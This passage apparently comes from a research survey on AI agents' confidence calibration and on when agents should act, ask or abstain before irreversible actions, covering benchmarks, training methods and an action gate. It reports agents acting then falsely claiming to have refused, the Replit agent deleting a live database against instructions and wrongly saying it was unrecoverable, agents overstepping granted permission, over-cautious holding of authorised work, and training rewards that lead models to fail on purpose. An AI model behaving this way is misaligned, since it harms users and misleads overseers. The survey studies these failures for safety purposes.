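| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 0.84 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule improved the score of all ten models tested on HLE. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their own uncertainty well but fail to act on it. The HLE results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because when answering loses points on average, declining at random would also raise the score. Even with the rule, no model scored above zero, which any model could have scored by declining every question. GPT-5 nano came closest, probably because its stated confidence was so low that it declined nearly every question under the rule. On questions this hard, the models' poor probability estimates were as much to blame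 for the low scores as their decisions about when to answer.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, on four-option science questions under six sets of payoffs. The models declined somewhat more often as the penalty for a wrong answer grew, but far less than they should have. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so there was never a reason to answer, yet the models declined only 6% to 42% of the time.

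The researchers then replaced the science questions with a pure gamble, in which one of four boxes held a prize. With the same payoffs, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. The models calculated an expected value in only 4 of 100 sampled responses to the science questions, compared with 95 of 100 responses to the gamble. They could do the arithmetic but rarely did it when they also had a hard question to think about.

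Judging by intuition can also make a model too cautious. One model was 95% confident in an answer that would gain 1 point if right and lose 8 if wrong. Answering would have gained 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average, but the model reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the gain. Newer models that reason at length might calculate this average more often, but the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models in the table still made poor decisions under large penalties.

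### When the decision moves and the confidence doesn't

How readily a model acts can also change when the stakes stay the same. In Aggarwal's share-price experiment, described at the start, showing models a panel of market indicators made them far more likely to make a prediction but barely changed their stated probabilities. Later tests suggest that the models were responding to how the panel looked. On a new set of questions, they made a prediction 24.5% of the time when they saw only a few figures, 37.6% when they saw a full panel, and 36.8% when the full panel contained figures from the wrong dates.

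The twelve models differed widely, and three Claude models produced most of the average effect. Four other models never made a prediction, although one of those mostly gave unreadable answers. Three others nearly always made one. All twelve did well on questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, so they had no trouble reading the panel.

Aggarwal then trained a small model (3 billion parameters) to decline unpredictable questions. The 540 training cases were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model made no predictions on the original 40 share-price questions, whatever evidence it saw, but still answered questions that the data could settle. With only 40 questions, its true rate of making predictions could be as high as 8.8%.

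The training worked only when the model had room to reason in writing. Aggarwal trained several versions and tested them with a prompt that asked only for a decision and a probability. Their accuracy on answerable questions was 46% to 78%, compared with 89% to 99% under a more natural prompt. On unpredictable questions, most versions still avoided making predictions, though they often asked for a web search that could not reveal the future. But one version, trained on 516 cases instead of 540, made a prediction with a probability on all 48 of the hardest crypto and weather questions. This is a concern for agents because the software around them often requires a rigid output format.

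### What question-answering tests leave out

In a penalty test, the prompt states *L* and the model only has to use it. An agent at work has to estimate *L* from clues, such as whether a folder is a temporary copy or the only one. A model could score perfectly on penalty questions and still delete a live database because it mistook it for a test copy. Another model might ignore point penalties but be careful with databases because its developers trained it to ask before deleting anything.

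Declining a quiz question is also safe and ends the matter, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave a customer with a cancelled booking and no replacement. An agent can often look something up, but it must do so before the irreversible step. Quizzes cannot test whether an agent does things in the right order, because answering a quiz question doesn't change anything.

### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

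*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as removing a necessary detail or making two records conflict, means that it should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

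Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models were right on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should abstain. One of the eight categories covers high-stakes actions whose danger the agent could recognise before using any tool.

| Model | Both tasks right, all pairs | Both tasks right, high-stakes pairs | Abstained correctly at high stakes, among pairs where it acted correctly on the other task |
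|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 48.1% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 43.3% | 51.0% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 44.8% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The 17 models averaged about 36% on the high-stakes pairs, compared with 46% on all pairs. High stakes therefore did not make the models better at telling when to act. The last column shows that some of the low scores come from models failing to carry out the legitimate task. When they could do the matching task, Claude Opus 4.7 usually abstained correctly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

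Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email, with tasks that only ask for a report. The agents correctly abstained on 58.5% of the tasks that change something and 61.8% of the reporting tasks, so they were no more careful when a mistake would have an effect outside the conversation. The comparison tests sensitivity to stakes only indirectly, since some changes are trivial and some reports are important.

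In 115 runs (2.6% of those in which the agent should have abstained), the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because it held too little money. In 74% of the failures in categories where problems emerge during a task, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on.

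### Does irreversibility change the decision?

To isolate the effect of irreversibility, a test has to change only that feature. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) did this with pairs of short scenarios, using 12 pairs for each of four features. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. Cleaning up means moving a thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other. Ten models read each scenario and chose whether to act, ask permission, request missing information or refuse.

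| Change to the scenario | Fall in how often the models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user did not ask for this action | 78.3 to 100 |
| The action cannot be undone | 16.7 to 63.3 |
| A mistake would be more costly | 0 to 65.0 |
| Other people will see the result | −1.7 to 16.7 |

Every model acted less often when the action was irreversible, but the models differed widely in how they responded to stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human annotators more often than any other model, on 73.4% of scenarios, yet its rate of acting did not change in any of the 12 stakes pairs. A model can therefore score well on agreement, as it can on average calibration, while failing to respond to the stakes.

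These figures are rough. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and irreversibility, something else changed too, such as whether the task could succeed. In the remaining stakes pairs, the effect of higher stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed. A large drop also isn't always correct, because an agent whose confidence is below the threshold in both versions of a scenario should abstain in both.

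The format of a decision also affected how often the models acted. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five formats, including a menu of options, a policy document and an open question. Claude Opus 4.8's rate varied by 4.2 points between formats, while GPT-OSS-20B's varied by 52.5. For the less stable models, format could matter more than whether the action was reversible.

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when doing a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks. A test in which a model judges proposed actions may therefore make it look more careful than it would be when acting. But the two settings differ in several ways, including that an agent choosing its own action can pick a safer one, such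 as moving a file to the Trash, and so have less need to ask.

Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, more often because of ordinary pressure to finish a task than because of hidden malicious instructions. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often.

Models are much more reliable at choosing between acting and asking when they have a written rule. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies on when to ask, and they chose correctly at least 97% of the time. These were short tests with a single decision, and a written rule may not be enough in a long session. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission.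 It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him he could not restore it.

Lemkin found that he could restore the data after all, so the agent had misjudged whether the damage was permanent, as well as breaking an explicit rule. An agent that misjudges permanence will apply the wrong threshold before acting, and may discourage its user from attempting a repair afterwards. Replit responded by separating its users' test databases from their live ones, which protects the live data even if the agent misjudges the stakes again.

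### Holding back authorised work

Agents can also be too cautious. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) wrote 106 workplace scenarios in which an agent is about to take an action such as issuing a notice or changing a customer's credit limit. The agent should go ahead in 56 scenarios and hold the action for review in the other 50. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

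Some of the scenarios are based on public scandals. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. Every model held back the notices. In a matching scenario, the agent is about to send one notice, and signed checks confirm that the debt is real and the procedure lawful. The model held back that notice too in 24 of the 30 combinations. No model approved a credit limit increase that had passed every fairness check.

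The prompt may have encouraged this. It told the models to ask only about materially risky actions, but it listed external and costly actions as examples, and a credit increase is arguably both. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three independent raters, the models wrongly held even more actions, 41.1%, but did almost as well on the reversed scandals as on the originals. The evidence that models hold too much is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so because a case resembles a scandal.

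Whether this is too much caution depends on the stakes. There were 471 wrong holds and 15 wrong approvals, from similar numbers of opportunities, so the wrong approvals do more harm in total if each is more than about 31 times as harmful as a wrong hold. But most actions at work are probably authorised, and if 99% are, that threshold rises to about 2,800 times. A hold may also be only a quick question to the user, which does far less harm than abandoning the task.

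One likely reason models are so cautious here and so rash in *AgentAbstain* is that Serdar and Mertayak's models only judged described actions, and Pochampally found that models ask more when judging than when doing. Serdar and Mertayak's scenarios also supply all the necessary information. They contrast these with UnderSpecBench, where coding agents receive instructions that omit details such as which system to change. Those agents overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. An agent can therefore hold back from work that someone has clearly authorised and still guess when an instruction is vague.

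Frequent unnecessary questions can also make the necessary ones less effective. Serdar and Mertayak cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Users who approve almost everything may stop reading the requests. Anthropic now offers a mode in which a separate classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex.

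### Permission that spreads from small chores

A user who tires of these questions may tell the agent to stop asking. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent remembers that instruction. They gave Claude models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

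In a new session, the agent faced one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Each task had a hidden problem that the agent could discover by checking or that gave it a reason to ask the user. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes had as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks, even though all the chores involved code.

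The agents had usually turned a remark about one chore into a general rule. Of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had. Narrower notes might not solve the problem, because transcripts of the original conversations, which add nothing to what the user said, still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%. The agents also skipped safety checks that they could have run without bothering the user.

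When a user says they dislike interruptions, this raises *c*, the penalty for asking, but doesn't change *L*, the loss from a wrong action. Under the earlier formula, an agent should act without asking when *p* is at least 1 − c/L. Suppose *c* rises from 1 to 3. For a chore that could lose 5, the threshold drops from 80% to 40%, so the agent should ask much less. For a payment that could lose 10,000, it drops only from 99.99% to 99.97%. The agents in this study behaved as though the user's dislike of interruptions gave them the same permission to act in both cases.

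Their nearly perfect record without notes shows that these models can recognise a dangerous action, but one friendly exchange about an unimportant file was enough to override their caution. The scenarios were simulated, and the software loaded the notes automatically in every session. In practice, an agent might not retrieve an old note about file clean-up when it handles a payment. Results varied among the study's newer models. On tasks where the agent applied a batch of decisions, Claude Sonnet 5 acted unsafely 33% of the time without memory and 63% of the time with a note.

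### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated task

So far we have treated the decision to act as a single step, but an agent usually takes many steps before an irreversible action. Suppose it takes 20 steps, states 99% confidence in each, and is right at each step 99% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step, but the chance that all 20 are right depends on how errors at different steps are correlated.

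| How the errors occur | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 82% |
| All together, from one shared cause | 99% |
| Never more than one in the same task | 80% |

If step 20 deletes a database, the agent should consider its confidence in the whole chain of steps, because deleting the database is a disaster if step 3 identified the wrong one. In the earlier example, the agent needed 98% confidence to delete without asking. Its 99% confidence in the last step is above that threshold, but if it is 99% confident in each of the 20 steps and the errors are independent, its confidence in the whole chain should be 82%, and it should ask.

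Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying calibrated step probabilities need not give the probability that the whole task succeeds. Their example has two steps that depend on one coin toss, each succeeding half the time. If both succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the step probabilities gives 25% in both cases, which is wrong even though each step's probability is calibrated. They also found that errors tend to cluster in a simulated household. Multiplying one model's accuracy at each of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of making no mistakes, but the model made none 62% of the time.

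A better approach is to ask the agent directly, at every step, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with the final results, using a measure they call trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). They did this in four settings, including the document-search experiment described at the start. In the table, positive gaps mean overconfidence.

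| Model and task | Tasks completed | TC-ECE | Gap early in the task | Gap late in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, document search | 65.7% | 0.125 | −9.6 points | +28.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, document search | 71.7% | 0.248 | +24.5 points | +60.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 51.4% | 0.209 | −11.7 points | +42.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 31.7% | 0.650 | +30.1 points | +83.2 points |

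All four models were badly overconfident late in their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most successful at document search but much worse calibrated than the older Qwen model on the same questions, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. Easy tasks finish early, so an agent still working near the step limit is probably failing. The models don't seem to allow for this, which partly explains their overconfidence. On the household tasks, a simple formula based only on the number of steps taken predicted success better than either model's stated confidence. Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

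An agent can also be underconfident about single steps while being overconfident about the whole task. Late in the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's estimate of the chance that its next step was right was 31 points too low, while its estimate of the chance that it would complete the task was 42 points too high. A developer who saw only the single-step figure might try to make the agent bolder.

Summarising the step confidences differently helps only a little. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard agent on the same household benchmark. Its ECE was 0.306 using its confidence at the last step, 0.286 using the average over all steps, and 0.255 using the lowest. In a simulated online shop, the three figures were almost the same, between 0.329 and 0.342.

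Using information from the whole run can greatly improve calibration. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a simple statistical model to 48 features of an agent's run, such as how the probabilities it gave to its own words changed from step to step. On HLE questions, this reduced ECE from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031. But the model's estimates were only slightly better at ranking successes above failures, with the area under the ROC curve rising from 0.614 to 0.644. Agents fail most HLE questions, so much of the drop in ECE could come from giving a low probability every time. On easier factual questions, the area under the curve rose more, from 0.655 to 0.752.

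Lin and colleagues' household experiment also shows why late warnings are of limited use. In runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models stated about 85% confidence in the mistaken step. They undid the damage in about six in ten of these runs but completed the task in no more than one in ten, because the repairs used up too many of their 50 steps. Most mistakes in a simulated household are reversible, but extra steps would not have helped if the first error had been a deletion without a backup.

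## Can stakes-sensitive confidence be trained or built in?

Developers have two main ways to make an agent cautious before it takes an irreversible action. They can train the model to require more confidence when the stakes are higher, or they can put a separate program, called a gate, between the agent's decisions and the outside world. Training has recently begun to work for answering questions, though only at moderate confidence thresholds. A gate can apply any threshold, but someone has to specify how large a loss each action could cause.

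### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Most tests give no credit for abstaining, which rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating a confidence target *t* in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected score of

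p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when *p* is above *t*. The rule is the same as the now-or-never threshold, with *G* = 1 and *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For example, a target of 90% means a penalty of 9.

Stating the confidence target lets one model serve people with different stakes. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits someone who wants a best guess will guess too often for someone who can't risk a mistake. A tester can also check the model without asking for a probability, by comparing its accuracy and errors across targets. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

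Telling current models the penalty for a wrong answer helps a little. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models 4,326 factual questions. When a wrong answer lost a point, announcing this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more at higher penalties, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Scores improved at every penalty when the models answered each question twice and, if the penalty was above zero, abstained when their two answers disagreed.

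### Why the first attempt at training failed

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a small model to follow these targets. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), drew a random target for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and it refused too many questions even at a target of zero, where it should always guess. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many thresholds at once.

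*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced the failure to a detail of the training method, which was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO has the model answer each question several times. It gives each answer an "advantage", which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

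Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets six right and two wrong. With a penalty of *L* for each wrong answer, the average reward is (6 − 2*L*)/8. A right answer scores (1 + *L*)/4 above that average, and a wrong one scores 3(1 + *L*)/4 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, which is about 0.433 × (1 + *L*), cancels the factor of 1 + *L*, so the normalized rewards don't depend on the penalty.

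| Target | Penalty | Advantages in GRPO (right, wrong) | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.58, −1.73 | 0.28, −0.83 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.58, −1.73 | 0.5, −1.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.58, −1.73 | 2.5, −7.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.58, −1.73 | 25, −75 |

The same cancellation happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and abstentions. The size of the penalty matters only if right answers, wrong answers and abstentions all appear in one group. For example, with five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of −0.44 at a target of 50% and +0.38 at a target of 90%. The negative advantage discourages abstaining and the positive one encourages it, as they should when 71% of the attempted answers are right. But He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer as training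 went on. Having the model answer 16 times instead of eight did not solve the problem.

### Making the penalty count

He and colleagues' own method, RLEC, does not divide by the standard deviation. This restores the effect of the penalty, but in the example it also gives a wrong answer 50 times as much influence at a target of 99% as at 50% (last column of the table). A few questions with high targets can therefore dominate what the model learns and make training unstable.

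To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ. This shrinks the gain and the penalty by the same factor, so the expected reward for answering is still positive only when the chance of being right is above the target. If *b* is 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses *t*, so neither the gain nor the penalty exceeds 1. But the gap between right and wrong is then the same at every target, and so are the advantages in the example, at 0.25 and −0.75. A model trained with *b* fixed at 1 again failed to tell the targets apart. RLEC therefore starts with *b* at 0, while the model is learning to distinguish the targets, and gradually raises it to 1.

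He and colleagues trained on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with ERT barely changed.

This shows that the model responds to the stated stakes, but 81% is well short of the 90% target. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, a model that is right 81% of the time loses an average of 0.9 points per answer. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, even a 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. The larger model met all its targets on AIME, a mathematics competition, probably because its training included many similar problems.

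Thresholds for irreversible actions are often higher than 90%, the highest target used in this training. He and colleagues tested targets up to 95% on AIME problems, and the model's behaviour continued to change smoothly. This is little evidence of how it would behave at 99% or 99.9%, and training at those targets is also difficult. If a model is right 99.5% of the time, 96% of groups of eight answers contain no errors, so every answer in those groups has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. When an error appears at a target of 99%, its advantage without the scaling is −87.5, so the model would have to learn from rare and very large corrections.

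All these results also come from questions with known answers. Training an agent to be careful with deletions would require many simulated deletions, each labeled as right or wrong. The agent would also need a target for each one, which real users rarely state.

### Training the stated probability instead

Developers can instead train a model to state an honest probability and leave the threshold to something else, such as the outside rule that improved models' scores in the last section. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and its confidence *p*, and receives

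y − (p − y)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with frequency *q*, the expected reward is q² − (p − q)². As with the ordinary Brier score, the model does best by being honest, but here it also gains from being right more often.

On a reading test from which the researchers had removed some of the evidence, RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1% against 63.0%) and reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. On six benchmarks that differed from the training questions, its ECE averaged 0.21, less than half the 0.46 of ordinary reinforcement learning but still far too high for an agent that needs 99% confidence before acting.

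RLCR keeps the stakes out of the probability, so a user can change the threshold without retraining the model. He and colleagues compared RLCR with RLEC by applying an outside threshold to RLCR's stated confidence. RLCR scored higher on average with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), while RLEC scored higher with the larger one (0.188 against 0.146). However, the confidence values from their RLCR model came only in steps of 10 percentage points. No outside rule could separate a 91% chance from a 99% one, so the method gave no usable signal at the thresholds that matter most for irreversible actions.

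Multiplying the squared error by a stakes weight *w* to fix this can reward a model for giving wrong answers on purpose. The weight is safe for scoring an agent whose behaviour is fixed, but a model in training can change its answers as well as its confidence. If the model honestly reports its confidence *q*, its expected reward is q − wq(1 − q), which is negative whenever *q* is below 1 − 1/w. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, its reward is zero. When *w* is 10, the model therefore does best by failing on purpose whenever it is less than 90% sure.

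*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in a small model with a weight of only 2. Accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest questions of a reading test and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest. On a set of mathematics problems, it dropped almost to zero. When Tan and colleagues removed the reward for correctness, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset, and some models answered "Unknown" with a stated confidence of 0.

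The weight is safe if it also multiplies the reward for being right, because the expected reward for honesty is then wq², which is never negative. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that a developer can average the confidence-target reward over many targets, with more weight on some than others, without giving the model a reason to fail deliberately. RLCR is one such average. Another gives every target equal weight without shrinking its rewards first, so the model earns *p* when right and p + ln(1 − p) when wrong. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence then loses 5.9 points, compared with 1.0 under RLCR.

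In their experiments, rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. But the model trained with this reward was right on only 33% of the easier problems in the same mathematics set, compared with 53% for a model trained only on correctness. Wu and colleagues used a milder reward that also emphasises extreme thresholds, and limited confidence to just short of 0% and 100% to keep the penalties finite. The upper limit has to be above the highest threshold a user needs, or the model's stated confidence can never be high enough for it to act.

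### Asking for caution in the prompt

Many developers use a model through an online service and can't retrain it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same behaviour from instructions alone. Their prompt asks for a confidence level, states the payoffs, and adds a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence was above 70%.

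A model can reduce its errors by refusing everything, so Zong and colleagues also tested whether it abstained on the right questions. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess. With the prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. It still answered 56% of the questions, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%. But a model that answered only when it was truly more than 70% likely to be right would have had an error rate below 30%.

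The simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain made the models abstain too often. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. I-CALM avoided this, and the payoff for abstaining had the most influence on how well the models chose when to answer. But for GPT-5 mini, an outside rule that kept only the most confident answers did slightly better than I-CALM, with an error rate of 32% at the same number of answers. Prompts are an easy way to make a model more cautious, but they don't guarantee that it reaches the stated threshold.

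The fine-tuning in Aggarwal's share-price study had a similar limitation, since the models' improved caution depended partly on the prompt format. A developer who wants one threshold to apply in every conversation may prefer to enforce it outside the model.

### A gate that knows the stakes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, built such a gate, AMV-Guard, for agents that rely on remembered information. In their main example, an agent stored a customer's address 60 days ago with a confidence of 72%. The agent should use the address without checking when posting routine documents, but confirm it before shipping something valuable. If it can't confirm the address, it should not send the parcel. The memory is the same in all three cases, so the agent can't decide what to do using only a score for how reliable the memory looks.

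They prove that, if a check is sometimes wrong and adds a small enough loss, the best choice moves from acting to checking and then to declining without a check as the possible loss from acting grows. Suppose the address is 90% likely to be right, declining means a loss of 10, and a check adds a loss of 1 and gives the right result 95% of the time. The table shows the expected loss for each option.

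| Loss if the address is wrong | Act now | Check first | Decline now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | Act |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 10 | Check |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 10 | Decline |

Checking is best when the loss is between about 25 and 1,520. Above that, the check is useless because even after a reassuring result, the 0.6% chance that the address is wrong is too high. A perfect check would be worth running at any higher stakes, provided the penalty for running it was less than 9. For a very dangerous action, the agent therefore needs a better check, and running a weak one first only adds another penalty.

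To apply this reasoning, AMV-Guard works out which remembered facts an action depends on, then uses details such as their age and source to estimate how likely each one is to be wrong. Recalibrating these estimates reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.319 to 0.082. The gate combines the estimates with the loss the action could cause, and runs a check if the benefit would outweigh the effort. It decides again after each result, until it allows the action, blocks it or sends the agent back to replan.

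The gate sometimes has to look two checks ahead, because two weak checks may together change a decision that neither could change alone. A gate that evaluated them one at a time would run neither. In one development test, evaluating checks in pairs raised the share of safe actions the gate allowed from 17% to 100%.

Wang and colleagues tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone-like tools, and AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. The "fixed policy" in the table uses the same estimates but doesn't adapt its checks as results arrive. Coverage is the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead.

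| Test and method | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Coverage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| ToolSandbox, fixed policy | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |
| AppWorld, always act | 19.0% | 0 | 100% | 35.5% |
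| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 5.60 | 37.4% | 11.0% |
| AppWorld, fixed policy | 8.4% | 2.66 | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 2.09 | 57.4% | 28.0% |

In ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard stopped every harmful action it could assess, let every safe one through, and spent a third less on checks than the fixed policy. Its low coverage is mostly appropriate, since two-thirds of the proposed actions were harmful. But 7% of all runs still ended in harm, because the gate checks whether an action's facts are right and can miss cases where the agent misunderstood the request or made a bad plan.

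The results were weaker on AppWorld, where the gate blocked almost 30% of safe actions and agents completed fewer tasks than without it. Wang and colleagues transferred only the gate's decision rule to AppWorld, recalibrated it, and reduced each action's many facts to a single one. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the harm from a bad action compares with the loss from an unfinished task.

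A separate test isolated the effect of the stakes by holding the action and the evidence fixed. The gate checked 0% of cases when the possible loss was low, 16% when it was medium and 63% when it was high. It let no harmful actions through at the highest level. When the researchers stopped it from using the size of the loss, it let harmful actions through in 64% of those cases.

### Getting the stakes wrong

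Both routes depend on an estimate of the loss. For the trained model, the target in the prompt has to reflect that estimate. AMV-Guard learned from its training data how to weight some kinds of failure, such as sending a message to the wrong recipient. But where a system gives no signal of how much harm an action did, people have to supply the losses by hand.

Understating a possible loss can do far more harm than overstating it. In the address example, suppose the gate treats a possible loss of 10,000 as if it were 10. It acts without checking, and the expected loss is 1,000, compared with 10 for declining. If it makes the opposite mistake, it declines a harmless delivery, and the loss is 10 instead of an expected 1. The first mistake adds 990 to the expected loss and the second adds 9. A cautious label is therefore a sensible default for an unfamiliar action, unless such actions are more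 than about 110 times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

An agent tends to gain from labeling actions low-stakes, and so does a developer who wants fewer interruptions. Wang and colleagues recommend that people document and audit the losses they set by hand, because a wrong value moves the boundary between acting and declining without any visible sign.

Labels can also fail when an agent moves to a new setting, where the same command may do far more harm. AMV-Guard had a related problem when Wang and colleagues tested it with unfamiliar tools and wording. It still found 92% to 96% of the facts on which an action's safety depended, but it let harmful actions through in 8% to 15% of cases. A gate cannot check facts it has not detected. Facts about the system, such as whether a backup exists, are safer to read from the system itself than to infer from a command's name.

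### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and encourages the model to keep working where it can and to make choices that people can reverse. But it asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions, and says that this is usually when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This is close to the rule for when to check first, in which a high *L* justifies asking even when *c* is substantial.

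OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm as one of its goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". An agent that follows this would choose a folder name without asking but would not guess which customer to refund.

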